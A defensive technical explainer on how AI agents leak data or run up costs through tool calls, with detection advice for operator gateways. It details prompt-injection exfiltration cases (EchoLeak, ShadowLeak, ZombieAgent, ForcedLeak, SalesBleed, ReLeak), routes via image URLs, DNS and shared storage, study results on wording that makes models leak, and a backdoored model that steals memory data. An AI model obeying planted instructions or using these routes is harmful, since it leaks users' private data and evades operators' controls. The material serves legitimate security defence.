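# Data Theft and Resource Exhaustion Through AI Agents' Tool Calls: Detection and Mitigation

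## How tool-calling agents work and how the two abuses enter

A large language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program called the host interprets some of that text as requests for actions, such as searching a mailbox, fetching a web page or sending a message, and carries them out. Each structured request is a tool call.

An attacker can abuse a tool-calling agent by steering the model into passing private data out through a tool call, which is called exfiltration, or by keeping the agent calling tools until the victim's money, computing capacity or allowance for the task runs out. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) treats the disclosure of user data as a failure of confidentiality and expensive tool loops as a failure of availability. When the damage is mainly a bill, the attack is usually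 called denial of wallet, a term from cloud computing. According to *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Kelly and colleagues formalised the term for serverless services, which charge customers by use, so an attacker can hurt a customer by causing use.

### The agent loop

Consider an office assistant with three tools. The tool search_mail looks through the user's mailbox, fetch_page retrieves a web page, and search_documents looks through the company's files. The first input to the model is 2,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments in which models process text and providers charge for it), and every tool result adds 1,000. The user asks the assistant to prepare notes for a meeting with a supplier. One run of the agent on such a task, from the request to the final answer or stop, is a session, and it goes like this:

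1. The host assembles the model's input: the operator's standing instructions, descriptions of the three tools, and the user's request. That makes 2,000 tokens.
2. The model generates output. Here the output is a tool call, made up of a tool's name (search_mail) and its arguments (the supplier's name). Nothing has happened in the world yet.
3. The host runs the call against the mail system, with whatever permissions the user or the operator has given it.
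4. The host adds the result to the conversation, which is now 3,000 tokens long, leaving aside the tool call itself, which is short.
5. The host sends the whole conversation back to the model. The provider bills all 3,000 input tokens, including the 2,000 it billed a moment ago, plus whatever the model generates next.

If the model now calls fetch_page for the supplier's website and then writes its notes, the third model input is 4,000 tokens. The provider has then billed a total of 9,000 input tokens for 4,000 tokens of distinct material, and the difference grows with every further call.

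Earlier results are sent again because a model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Some hosts rebuild the history themselves and others let the provider store it, but Zhang and colleagues point out that either design can carry old tool results into later billable inputs. Providers commonly charge a lower rate for input they have recently processed and cached, but they still charge for it. A 2,000-token start is not unusually large. Zhang and colleagues cite usage data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many model providers, in which the average sequence grew from under 2,000 tokens in late 2023 to over 5,400 by late 2025.

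Two properties of this loop leave it open to abuse. First, the model receives the user's request, a colleague's e-mail and a stranger's web page as one run of text. Second, the model cannot see what the session has cost so far unless the host supplies a figure, and a next step that looks useful for the task is enough to prompt another call.

### MCP and the gateway

Developers once wrote a separate connector for every tool. Many now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting a host to tools that outside servers offer. An office assistant could use search_mail from one company's MCP server and fetch_page from another's.

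The version of MCP dated 28 July 2026 makes each protocol request stateless, so a server can handle it without remembering earlier ones. Conversation history still accumulates, because the protocol leaves the host to assemble the conversation, and the host must still include earlier results in what it gives the model. MCP also recommends that hosts check structured results against a format the tool has declared in advance. This check catches malformed results, but as Zhang and colleagues note, it sets no economic limit, because a result in the correct format can still provoke a long run of further calls.

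Limits must be enforced where the model cannot bypass them. The natural place is a gateway, a checkpoint run by the operator that every model call and tool call passes through. MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, keeps *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. It recommends validating tool calls, arguments and permissions before execution, and tool outputs before they return to the model. Zhang and colleagues add a check just before the next model call, when the host can still decide whether an old result is worth paying for again.

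MITRE also advises limiting how many requests each user may submit. That limit alone is too coarse for agents, because a session with hundreds of tool calls would begin with one request from one honest user, just as the meeting notes example did. The gateway therefore has to count the calls within the session.

Operators cannot assume that the tools they connect will count usage for them. Zhang and colleagues scanned 3,830 public repositories of MCP server and transport code for four types of safeguard and found visible signs of any of them in only 71. The scan provides little evidence about private gateways, where operators may well enforce limits, but it suggests that tools rarely come with these safeguards.

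A gateway also records only what passes through it. MITRE warns that an agent can trigger an installed application without selecting it as a tool, for instance through a link that opens the application. Such calls may bypass the user's confirmation and may also bypass the gateway.

### Two ways in

The best-known way in is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content that the agent will read, and the model follows them. Natanzi and Tang list documents, web pages, e-mails, code repositories and tool results as carriers for these instructions. The attacker needs no account with the victim and never interacts with the assistant directly. An attacker can reach the office assistant by sending the user an e-mail that search_mail later returns, or by owning a page that fetch_page later retrieves.

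Models are useful because they follow instructions written in ordinary language, and Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, says this is also why they obey a stranger's e-mail. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that models cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from because all text ends up in a single sequence of tokens. An operator can lower the odds of obedience by telling the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text. But the same model may respond differently to the same input on two occasions, and an attacker can phrase an instruction in endless ways.

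The evidence that this happens to real products is strong, though most of it comes from researchers. Willison lists seventeen systems in which researchers reported the flaw between April 2023 and June 2025, including ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot, Slack and Google's NotebookLM. MITRE grades indirect injection as "Demonstrated", one grade below "Realized", which it uses for techniques that attackers have used in actual incidents.

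The other way in is a hostile tool. Its maker may have intended harm from the start, or someone may have broken into an honest maker's server later. Either way, the operator has already approved the tool, and the host calls it during normal work. Natanzi and Tang separate attackers who control outside content from those who tamper with plug-ins and tool manifests (the files that describe what a tool does), because the usual defences differ. They list labels recording where text came from, lists of permitted sources, and narrow permissions as defences against planted content, and signed software, sandboxes, and dependency scans as defences against tampered tools.

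That division is useful, but a hostile tool falls on both sides of it. A signature proves who published the tool's code, but not what a remote server will return later. Zhang and colleagues base their threat model on this gap. Their attacker controls only the content that one approved remote tool returns, and has no credentials, no access to the victim's network and no view of the model's hidden instructions. The returned text can be plausible, well formed and within content policy, and the agent can keep working on the user's original task, so filters that look for a hijacked task would have little to detect.

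Planted text and hostile tools can each cause both data theft and resource exhaustion. Planted text can direct the model to send mail contents elsewhere or to make one lookup after another. A hostile tool can prompt the model to make more calls, and it can also steal data without influencing the model, because its operator receives the arguments of every call to it. If an outsider's server provided fetch_page, that outsider would see every address the assistant requested.

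### Willison's three conditions

Willison argues that an attacker can easily use planted instructions to trick an agent into handing over private data if the agent has three capabilities: access to that data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out.

The office assistant has all three, although none of its tools looks like a way to send anything. Both search_mail and search_documents reach private data. Untrusted content arrives through fetch_page and also through search_mail, since anyone can email the user. The outward channel is fetch_page, because the host has to send a request to a page's server to retrieve the page, and the request itself carries information. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, load an image or offer the user a link to click as a possible way to send data out.

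MCP encourages users to mix tools from different sources, which makes it easy to create this combination by accident. Each tool may be harmless in the setting its maker had in mind. The risk comes from combining them, so approving tools one at a time will miss it. A single tool can also have all three capabilities, as in Willison's example of GitHub's official MCP server.

Willison advises users who combine tools themselves to avoid the combination. He scorns products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, because he considers 95% a failing grade in web security. This criticism holds for a filter used alone, since an attacker who can try again needs only one success, but it is weaker against a filter that backs up a fixed rule on where data may go. His report that vendors promptly fixed almost all the flaws on his list supports such a rule, since they usually closed the outward channel without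 making the model harder to fool.

Resource exhaustion requires much less than data theft. An assistant that can only read public web pages, without search_mail or search_documents, has no private data to lose, but a hostile page or tool can still keep it fetching. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about their attack, which works through public retrieval, weather or debugging tasks. If the assistant instead keeps search_documents but loses every tool that touches the outside world, it can no longer leak data through a tool call, but a hostile file in the company's store can still trap it in a loop. The two abuses share only one condition, that attacker-controlled text reaches the model. An operator who has broken up Willison's combination has therefore dealt with theft but may have done nothing about resource exhaustion.

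### What the gateway should record

Detection depends on the trace, the ordered record of a session's model calls and tool calls. The gateway should record nine pieces of information about each call. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for how software reports its activity, already names several of them, and using those names lets monitoring products from different vendors read the same record. OpenTelemetry's basic unit is the span, which records one timed operation.

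| Field | What the gateway writes down | Nearest OpenTelemetry field |
|---|---|---|
| Session | One identifier shared by every call in the run | gen_ai.conversation.id |
| Tool | The tool's name and the server that offers it | gen_ai.tool.name, on an execute_tool span |
| Arguments | What the model asked the tool to do | Tool call details; also inside gen_ai.input.messages |
| Destination | Who receives the data: a web host, a mail recipient, an outside server | Custom field; server.address on a model call is the model's own server |
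| Sizes | Length of the arguments and of the result | Custom field |
| Origin labels | Where each piece of data came from and who may receive it | Custom field, filled in by the host |
| Token counts | Input, cached input and output, as the provider reports them | gen_ai.usage.input_tokens, gen_ai.usage.output_tokens, and cache attributes |
| Duration | Start and end of the call | The span's own timing |
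| Error | The kind of failure, if any | error.type |

The standard fields work well for detecting resource exhaustion but poorly for detecting data theft. The standard developed around debugging and billing, which rely on token counts, timing and errors. Origin labels exist only if the host creates them. The destination often has to be inferred, because it may be a recipient named in the tool's arguments. The table in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* includes server.address, but that field identifies the model provider, so a monitoring rule that treated it as the tool's destination would never raise an alarm.

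Token counts should come from the provider's report. When the provider stores the conversation, the request passing through the gateway may contain only the newest message, while the provider processes and bills for the full history. A gateway that estimated cost from the size of the request would then greatly underestimate it.

In the same table, message content is opt-in, so an operator who keeps the defaults may find that the record lacks the arguments a theft investigation needs. There is a decent reason to leave content out, because a log of every argument and result is a second copy of the user's mail, and Natanzi and Tang count logs and telemetry among the places from which private data can leak. The gateway can store the content under tighter access than the rest of the trace and keep sizes, destinations and labels in the open part. It also helps to store each result only once. Because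 gen_ai.input.messages holds the chat history sent to the model, logging it in full for every model call repeats old results in the log, just as the agent loop repeats them in the billed input.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are still changing. The April 2026 copy of its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* marks the span for a model call as "Development", and the project has since moved all its generative AI conventions to a separate repository. Version 1.37 renamed the field that identifies the provider. According to Greptime (2026), a database vendor, version 1.38 added details of tool calls, 1.39 added conventions for MCP, 1.40 added attributes for cached tokens, and 1.41 made the tool's name a required part of an execute_tool span's name. Vendors' documentation does not always keep up. Axiom's, for example, lists a field called gen_ai.tool.arguments,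 which may not match the official name. An alarm that refers to a renamed field can fail silently, so the operator should stay on one version and test the alarms after every upgrade.

### How OWASP and MITRE classify the two abuses

OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of web security flaws, also ranks the risks of applications built on language models. It published the current Top 10 in August (OWASP, 2026). SC Media reports that prompt injection ranks first, sensitive information disclosure second, excessive agency third and unbounded consumption sixth. According to OWASP, contributors tested expert opinion against thousands of real incidents for this edition. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, concludes that defenders should proceed by "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and put enforceable controls around what a system can reach and do.

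The OWASP list has no separate entry for theft through a tool call, which instead spans three entries. Prompt injection is the way in, disclosure is the harm, and excessive agency (giving a system more tools or permissions than its work requires) lets a manipulated model carry out the theft. Exhaustion fits under unbounded consumption, the tenth entry in the 2025 edition, which covers both denial of service and denial of wallet. That category extends beyond the abuse of agents. SC Media's series on the 2025 list, for example, includes the use of crafted queries to copy a model.

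MITRE's entries are narrower and closer to the activity visible at a gateway. In MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* (technique AML.T0086), an attacker places sensitive data in the input of a tool that can perform write operations, such as sending mail or updating a customer record. The entry covers a legitimate tool invoked through prompt injection, a malicious tool, and a poisoned tool that alters the inputs or destination of a separate, legitimate tool while the user works normally.

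MITRE classifies resource exhaustion under *Cost Harvesting* (AML.T0034), which it distinguishes from hijacking because the attacker wants to make the victim pay for computing power rather than to use that power. MITRE divides the technique into floods of simple queries, small numbers of very demanding ones, and an agent-specific form called *Agentic Resource Consumption* (AML.T0034.002), in which injected prompts or poisoned tool data push an agent into needless queries, wide fan-outs of calls, or loops where it keeps delegating tasks to itself.

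MITRE also runs D3FEND, a catalogue that links attacks to countermeasures through the files, processes and network traffic they touch. The exfiltration and agentic consumption entries are well named, but D3FEND does not yet link either of them to countermeasures.

The definition of AML.T0086 refers to tools that can write, while fetch_page appears only to read. A defender who took the definition literally and monitored only tools that write would miss the one tool through which the office assistant reaches the outside world.

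## How data leaves through a tool call

Suppose a stranger e-mails the user of the office assistant and mentions the supplier by name. The message contains instructions for any AI system that reads it, placed below some ordinary business talk. The user never opens it. A week later the user asks the assistant for notes on the supplier meeting, and search_mail returns the stranger's message along with the real correspondence because both match the search.

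If the model follows the planted text, it searches the mailbox again, this time for the most the company is willing to pay, and the mail system returns a private thread with the figure. The model then writes the figure into an address on the stranger's web server and calls fetch_page with that address. Web servers usually log requested addresses, so the stranger can read the figure in the log. The server returns a harmless page, and the model finishes the notes the user asked for.

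The theft took three tool calls, and a host that checked each one against the assistant's permissions would have allowed all of them.

| Call | Why the host allows it | What it does for the thief |
|---|---|---|
| search_mail, for the supplier's name | The user may read this mailbox | Brings the planted instructions into the conversation |
| search_mail, for the price | The user may read this mailbox | Brings the private figure into the conversation |
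| fetch_page, for an outside address | The assistant may read public web pages | Delivers the figure to the stranger's server |

Computer security has long called this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. A stranger who cannot read the mailbox can get the assistant to search it, and the assistant cannot reliably tell that search from one that serves the user. Defenders have no intruder to look for, as they would with a stolen password, because the account, tools and permissions are all the expected ones. Check Point, a security company, calls an agent in this position a "coerced insider". Its report, quoted in TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, explains that an attacker only has to persuade the model to use access "granted for entirely legitimate reasons".

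The usual remedy for a confused deputy is to attach the requester's authority to each request, so that the deputy can do no more for someone than that person could do alone. That works when the program can identify the requester, but a model's tool call does not show whether the user's request or the stranger's e-mail prompted it. Tightening the permissions of individual tools does not help much either, since the user wants the assistant to search mail and open web pages. The host can refuse the third call based on its destination or what the conversation already contains, neither of which appears in the tool's permissions.

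### The arguments of sending tools

The simplest way for data to leave is through a tool meant to deliver content, such as one that sends e-mail, posts messages, updates records or uploads files. The model puts the private data in the arguments, and the host delivers it.

Aaron Costello, who leads research on cloud software at the security company AppOmni, tested this on ServiceNow, a platform that businesses use to handle support tickets. ServiceNow agents can divide a job among themselves. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* describes how Costello added a line to a ticket telling any AI agent to send him data from someone else's ticket. The agent that read it called on other agents, including one that could read customer records and one that could send e-mail, and together they carried out the request. An operator who checked each agent separately for Willison's three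 conditions might have approved them all, because only the agents as a group met all three.

ServiceNow told Costello that the system was working "as designed". It updated its documentation and warned customers about the risk, but left the feature on by default. Costello says the only real fix is to have a person approve such actions, which he admits would defeat much of the purpose of automation. That seems too pessimistic, because a rule that kept one customer's ticket data from going to another would have stopped his test without a person's approval, although someone would have to write and maintain it.

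Rules about recipients can also fail when a message goes only to the user. Willison (2026) describes a flaw, reported in May, in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could e-mail the user's own inbox without approval. This exception seemed safe, but the message could contain images stored on outside servers. When the user opened it, the mail display requested those images and so passed data to whoever ran the servers. The agent could also obtain OneDrive links that let anyone who had them download a file without signing in, so leaking a short link was enough to expose the file.

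### Addresses fetched from the web

The thief in the supplier example used this channel, through fetch_page.

Researchers at the security company Radware found that one crafted e-mail could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which browses the web to write reports, leak data from a user's Gmail inbox. They named the attack ShadowLeak. The request carrying the data left from OpenAI's cloud, so the victim's employer could not have seen it on its own network. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* (2026), OpenAI responded by allowing ChatGPT to open web addresses only exactly as it had received them.

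The rule stops a model from sending data by writing it into an address, but Radware's Zvika Babo found a way around it, which he called ZombieAgent. The attacker supplied a fixed set of addresses in advance, and the private data determined which of them ChatGPT opened. ChatGPT did not alter any of the addresses, and the attacker recovered the data from which ones it opened. Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub were among the services at risk. Babo reported the flaw in September 2025, OpenAI fixed it in mid-December, and Radware published its report on 8 January 2026.

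Anthropic had a similar rule for the page-fetching tool in its Claude app, with a similar gap. Claude could open addresses that the user had typed or that Anthropic's search tool had returned, but it could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. Willison reported in July 2026 that Ayush Paul had built a site that got Claude to reveal the user's name, home city and employer, which it remembered from earlier conversations, through the links it chose to follow. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it stopped the tool from following links in fetched pages.

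In both products, the rule checked whether the model had changed an address. The attacker had written the addresses himself, so the model did not need to change them. A rule that checks who supplied the address would cover this case.

A list of approved sites can still let data out. Google's coding tool Antigravity limited its browser to approved sites by default, but in November 2025 researchers at PromptArmor showed that the list included a service where anyone can create an address and read the requests sent to it. A web page they planted could therefore send cloud credentials from a developer's files to that service.

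### Images and links that the interface displays

An attacker may not need a fetching tool. Many chat interfaces interpret Markdown, in which a line of text can stand for an image stored elsewhere. When the model's answer contains such a line, the user's browser requests the image without waiting for a click. If the image's address contains private data, the data goes with the request. The gateway processes the answer as ordinary text and has no record of the request, which comes from the browser. A link is slower because someone has to click it or a program has to open it automatically.

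The best-known case is EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, published it on 11 June 2025, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws. Zenity, another security company, describes how a crafted e-mail entered Copilot's context and led Copilot to put sensitive content in an image address. The user's software then requested the image automatically. The attack was "zero-click", meaning the victim did not have to open the message or click on anything. Copilot's content security policy, which lists the places a browser may load content from, did not stop the request because the attackers' address went through a Microsoft domain that the policy trusted.

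TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports that Microsoft introduced a content security policy after EchoLeak, but Zenity's account describes one as already in place during the attack. Microsoft probably tightened an existing policy. Either way, the policy controls only what the user's browser loads.

The same researchers went around it. Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and on 3 December 2026 its researchers published three more zero-click attacks on Copilot. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, presents them as successors to EchoLeak. Each begins with an e-mail that Copilot reads while helping the user with something else, and each exposes whatever the victim may open in Microsoft 365, including mail, documents and financial information. They differ in how the data gets out, and two of them rely on an address that some Microsoft service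 opens on the attacker's behalf:

- In the first, Copilot put the data in an image address and Microsoft's search engine, Bing, fetched the image. The browser contacted only a Microsoft service, and Bing contacted the attacker's server.
- In the second, Copilot created a document containing such an address and saved it to the company's cloud storage. A Microsoft service that processes saved files in the background then opened the address. The researchers reproduced this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. As Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* notes, the request could go out after the conversation had ended.

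According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft patched the document route on 11 November and the Bing route on 15 November. Cato, which had reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August, knew of no affected customers.

Bing also served as the relay in SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), which researchers at Varonis found in the enterprise version of Copilot. The attack required one click on a crafted link, which made Copilot search the victim's data and put what it found in an image address. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* reports that Microsoft has fixed the flaw without customers having to act. A company that runs many services has many programs that open web addresses for legitimate reasons, such as checking a file or finding a similar picture, and any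 of them can pass data along.

Approving a domain also approves everything strangers can set up on it. The e-mail application Superhuman allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms. In January 2026, Willison described how a planted e-mail had used this permission to submit the contents of dozens of a user's messages, including financial, legal and medical ones, to an attacker's form. Superhuman treated the report as a serious incident and issued a fix.

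### Domain-name lookups

Before a program can connect to a website, it has to convert the site's name into a numerical address using the Domain Name System (DNS). DNS forwards the lookup until it reaches a server responsible for that domain. An attacker who owns the domain can therefore receive data included in the name being looked up, even if the program never connects to the site. This route stays open if an operator blocks web traffic but allows DNS lookups.

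Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relationships, encountered both the image route and the lookup route in its AI agent platform, Agentforce. In September 2025 researchers at Noma Security disclosed ForcedLeak. They planted text through Web-to-Lead, a form that lets the public register interest in a product and adds their entries to Salesforce's records. When an employee later asked the agent about the entry, the agent displayed an image whose address contained other prospects' e-mail addresses. Salesforce limited images to approved domains, but the registration of one of those domains had lapsed, and the researchers bought it. Itay Ravia, the head of Aim Labs, told The Hacker News (2025) that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak. Salesforce corrected its list of approved domains and introduced Trusted URLs, which stops agents from producing links to unapproved domains.

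SalesBleed used the same form a year later. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Zenity's researchers planted instructions in a Web-to-Lead entry, and an Agentforce agent followed them while processing the entry during its normal work. The agent looked up company names, deal sizes and other customer data and sent them out through DNS, bypassing Trusted URLs. The attacker needed no Salesforce account, and the victim did not have to click anything. Zenity notes that the instructions could have requested anything the agent's record-search tool could reach, which typically includes accounts and contacts. Zenity reported the flaws in June 2026, Salesforce finished fixing the bypass on 18 August, and Zenity published its findings on 24 September.

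The fix closed the gap in Trusted URLs, but, as Zenity argued more broadly, an agent that still meets Willison's three conditions will also be open to the next gap.

Data could also leave ChatGPT's code environment through DNS. OpenAI runs the programs ChatGPT writes in a sandbox, an isolated environment without normal internet access. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026), published on 30 March, showed that a single malicious prompt could make a normal conversation leak the user's messages and uploaded files. A custom version of ChatGPT built by an attacker could exploit the same weakness. Security Point Break's *ChatGPT Issue Could Have Enabled Silent Data Leakage* (2026) identifies the route as DNS and reports that OpenAI said it had already found the underlying problem and had fully deployed a fix on 20 February.

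The third of Cato's attacks (CVE-2026-78501) exploited a more basic flaw in Copilot's sandbox. Microsoft's documentation stated that the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic, but the researchers ran code in it that sent confidential data directly to an outside server. According to TechRadar, the restriction depended partly on settings inside the sandbox, which the code running there could remove. Microsoft patched the flaw on 17 September and rated its severity 8.6 out of 10. Network limits on a sandbox have to be applied from outside, because an attacker who controls the model also controls the code it runs.

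### Storage that two accounts can both reach

After OpenAI closed the DNS route, ChatGPT's sandboxes still needed one connection, to JFrog Artifactory, an internal service from which they could download the third-party software packages that programs often depend on. Sandboxes belonging to different accounts could not contact each other, but they could all reach Artifactory.

Check Point reported on 8 September 2026 that it could move data between ChatGPT accounts using properties, the short notes that Artifactory lets users attach to the packages it stores. The credentials in each sandbox allowed programs to write properties as well as read them, according to IlSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account*, so Check Point did not have to steal a password or gain extra privileges. The researchers wrote a property from one account and read it from another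 moments later. They compared the result to a clipboard shared between sandboxes that were supposed to be separate.

They then used it to steal data. The victim's session first had to receive a planted instruction, for instance through a shared conversation, a prompt the victim had copied, or a custom GPT. That instruction told ChatGPT to check the shared notes for further instructions while answering the victim's question. In the demonstration, ChatGPT read e-mail from the victim's connected Gmail account and copied the contents into the notes, where the attacker's session collected them. This all happened in a single turn, while the victim received an ordinary answer.

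The victim saw little sign of the theft. Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026) reports that the answer had a small label, "Talked to Gmail", which appeared only after ChatGPT had read the mail. By then the user could not have stopped the theft, and a user who had asked about e-mail would have had no reason to be suspicious. The conversation itself was at risk even with no services connected, and each connected service, such as Google Drive, Microsoft Teams or GitHub, exposed more data.

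OpenAI has shut down the Artifactory instance involved. The flaw was limited in that an attacker could not simply pick a ChatGPT user and read their mail. But it is the hardest of these cases to catch by monitoring OpenAI's network border, because both ends of the transfer were inside OpenAI and the data never had to cross that border to reach the attacker's account.

An agent can also send data to a thief's account on a service that its operator trusts. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could send web traffic only to a short list of domains, including the one for Anthropic's API. Willison reported in January 2026 that researchers at PromptArmor had planted instructions containing the key to their own Anthropic account. The agent uploaded the user's files to that account, where the researchers could retrieve them. Many monitoring systems record the destination only as a web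 host, so they would miss this theft because the domain was an expected one.

### How often models follow planted instructions

All of these thefts depend on the model obeying the attacker. The disclosures reveal little about how often it does, because researchers who report a flaw have usually searched for an approach that works. Cato's team, for example, used AI agents to write and test malicious e-mails against Copilot. Its successes show that Copilot could be fooled, but not how often such e-mails work.

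In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) measured how often a fixed set of attacks succeeded in a small laboratory setting. They gave a model a fake secret, a rule against sending it anywhere except one trusted server, and a harmless task such as summarising a web page. The tools only recorded what the model tried to do, so nothing could leak. The researchers tested each attack by running the task with a clean page and with a poisoned page that contained planted instructions. They counted a success only if the model tried to leak the secret with the poisoned page but not with the clean one.

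Each model was tested with ten kinds of plainly worded attack, 20 times each. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the strongest model, leaked no data in 200 attempts. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, leaked data in 10% of attempts, and Meta's small open model Llama 3.1 8B did so in 19.5%.

Rahman and Kim then rewrote one of the attacks so that sending the secret looked like a routine part of the task. They tested eight versions, one of which kept the plain wording. GPT-4o leaked the secret in 64 of 160 attempts and GPT-4o mini in 100 of 160. Five of the six models in the study were vulnerable to rewording, but the wording that worked varied by model. One version succeeded every time with GPT-4o and never with GPT-4o mini.

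The averages are not very stable. When Rahman and Kim repeated the GPT-4o test, it leaked in 51 of 160 attempts instead of 64. They also tried five paraphrases of one successful attack ten times each, and the success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, with an average of 52%. Rahman and Kim calculate that an attacker who tried three of the five would have about a 96% chance of finding one that worked. That estimate is based on only five wordings, all adapted from a page already known to succeed. Thirteen pages that they wrote from scratch failed in all 130 attempts. An attacker who has seen a working example therefore has a much better chance of success than one who has not, so defenders have reason to care when working attacks become public.

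The rule against disclosure made little difference. GPT-4o leaked in 31.9% of attempts with the rule and 38.1% without it, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. Rahman and Kim conclude that the rule did not come into play because the model never recognised the step as disclosure, not because it overrode a refusal. A broader rule that forbade revealing the secret in any form cut leaks to zero, but leaks rose to 48.8% when they replaced the general phrase with a list of specific prohibited behaviours.

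Training a model to resist planted instructions doesn't fully prevent leaks either. In the same study, a model trained with a published method for doing this still leaked data in 32.5% of attempts.

These numbers describe a simplified situation in which the secret was already in the model's context and had no legitimate use, and the model made only one decision. The thief in the supplier example needs the model to go wrong twice, first by searching for the price and then by sending it, which should lower the rate. All six models also date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since trained newer ones against this kind of attack.

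The only test of a finished product had a better result. Rahman and Kim tried their attacks on ChatGPT, and it did not leak the secret in any of 48 valid attempts. They do not know why, because they could not see what protections OpenAI had placed around the model. By the statistical method they use for their other results, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 7%.

Even a much lower success rate would matter to a large organisation. If an attacker sent the same e-mail to 500 employees, and each employee's assistant read it and had a 1% chance of obeying, the attacker could expect about five successes. Cato's work suggests that wording still affects whether current products obey an attacker. TechRadar reports that Copilot refused a direct instruction but obeyed when the researchers presented it as a routine business requirement. OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection is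 "unlikely to ever be fully solved", in a statement quoted by eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session*.

### When someone has tampered with the model

The attacks described so far trick a model that nobody has tampered with, but an attacker can also corrupt the model before the victim installs it. Many organisations download open models that other people have fine-tuned for a particular profession, and they have no practical way to inspect what that training taught the model to do.

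Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, demonstrate such an attack, which they call Back-Reveal. The attacker trains an open model further and publishes it as a specialist assistant. The extra training adds a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions, in this case when the user's question contains a particular combination of ordinary words from the profession. The attacker also trains the model on normal questions without those words, so that it behaves well otherwise and a short trial is unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

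When the condition is met, the model makes two tool calls. The first retrieves user data from the agent's memory, such as name, location, contact details and past conversations. The second looks like a search for reference material, but it sends this data to a server the attacker runs. The model then answers the question helpfully. It can also make a genuine search at the same time, so the harmful request appears beside a normal one in the trace.

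The attacker's server can also reply. Zhang and Pei had it return relevant-looking text that nudged the model to get more personal information from the user, which the model could send in later turns. An attack that first takes only a name and location can therefore collect more as the conversation continues.

In the supplier example, a filter might catch the stranger's instructions in the e-mail before the model reads them, but a backdoored model can start stealing data without such a message because the instructions are part of the model. The agent's usual filters do check the attacker's replies, but Zhang and Pei trained a separate program to phrase those replies as plain factual statements, without the explicit commands that many filters look for.

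The attack works only if the agent can reach the attacker's server. Zhang and Pei assume an agent that can read stored user data and send requests anywhere, which they say is common among people who run open models on their own machines. They acknowledge that centrally hosted services with strict lists of permitted connections are less exposed. A backdoored model inside the office assistant could find the price, but like the stranger who sent the e-mail, it would still need a call that could send the price out.

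## Signs of data theft in tool-call records

Whether the instruction to steal data comes from a stranger's e-mail or a backdoor in the model, the data reaches the thief only through a call that sends it out. If that call passes through the gateway, it leaves a record that the operator can search for signs of theft. Seven signs are useful, but legitimate work can trigger any of them, so the operator also needs to know their innocent causes.

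### Destinations and arguments

The simplest sign is a call to a new destination. The gateway keeps a list of the web hosts, mail domains and outside servers that the organisation's agents have contacted, and it flags any call to one not on the list. This catches data sent straight to the attacker's own server, but it misses theft through a service the organisation already uses, such as the upload to a thief's Anthropic account, unless the list records accounts as well as hosts.

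New suppliers, new customers and web research all trigger this signal. trackr.live's *Tool-Call Divergence*, a practitioner's post with no named author, calls such a rule meaningless for agents that browse the open web and recommends separate network rules for those agents. The gateway should not clear a host after a single visit. If it did, and an attacker emailed 500 employees, the first successful theft would add the attacker's server to the list, and the gateway would ignore later thefts to the same server.

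The gateway can also compare the length and randomness of each argument with what the same tool usually receives. The usual measure of randomness is entropy, the sum of −p log₂ p over the different characters in a string, where p is each character's share of the string. A string in which 64 characters occur equally often has an entropy of 6 bits per character, while ordinary English has about 4.

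Long or random-looking arguments can be a sign of bulk data packed into a web address. Links to images and downloads often contain long random-looking identifiers too, and according to trackr.live, these will probably cause many false alarms in the first week, until the operator has listed the usual content hosts. Entropy, a measure of randomness, is also unreliable for short strings, so it can miss a small piece of stolen data such as a price.

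### Private text that reappears in outgoing calls

A more specific sign is that text a private tool returned earlier in the session appears in the arguments of an outgoing call. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, links two calls if the first 50 characters of one result reappear in a later argument, or if any of the result's first five words does, counting only words longer than four characters. The method skips results longer than 1,000 characters to avoid chance matches.

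That shortcut suits Zavrak's purpose of mapping how calls depend on each other, but it would miss the supplier theft, where each result is 1,000 tokens long, or roughly 4,000 characters. A gateway checking for theft should compare the whole result and give more weight to rare strings. A match on the price is much stronger evidence than a match on the supplier's name, because the price appears in one private thread and the name in hundreds of messages.

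Ordinary work often produces overlap, because replies quote the message they answer and the assistant may take the supplier's web address from a mail signature. Checking for overlap also detects only copying, so it may miss private text that the model has summarised or translated.

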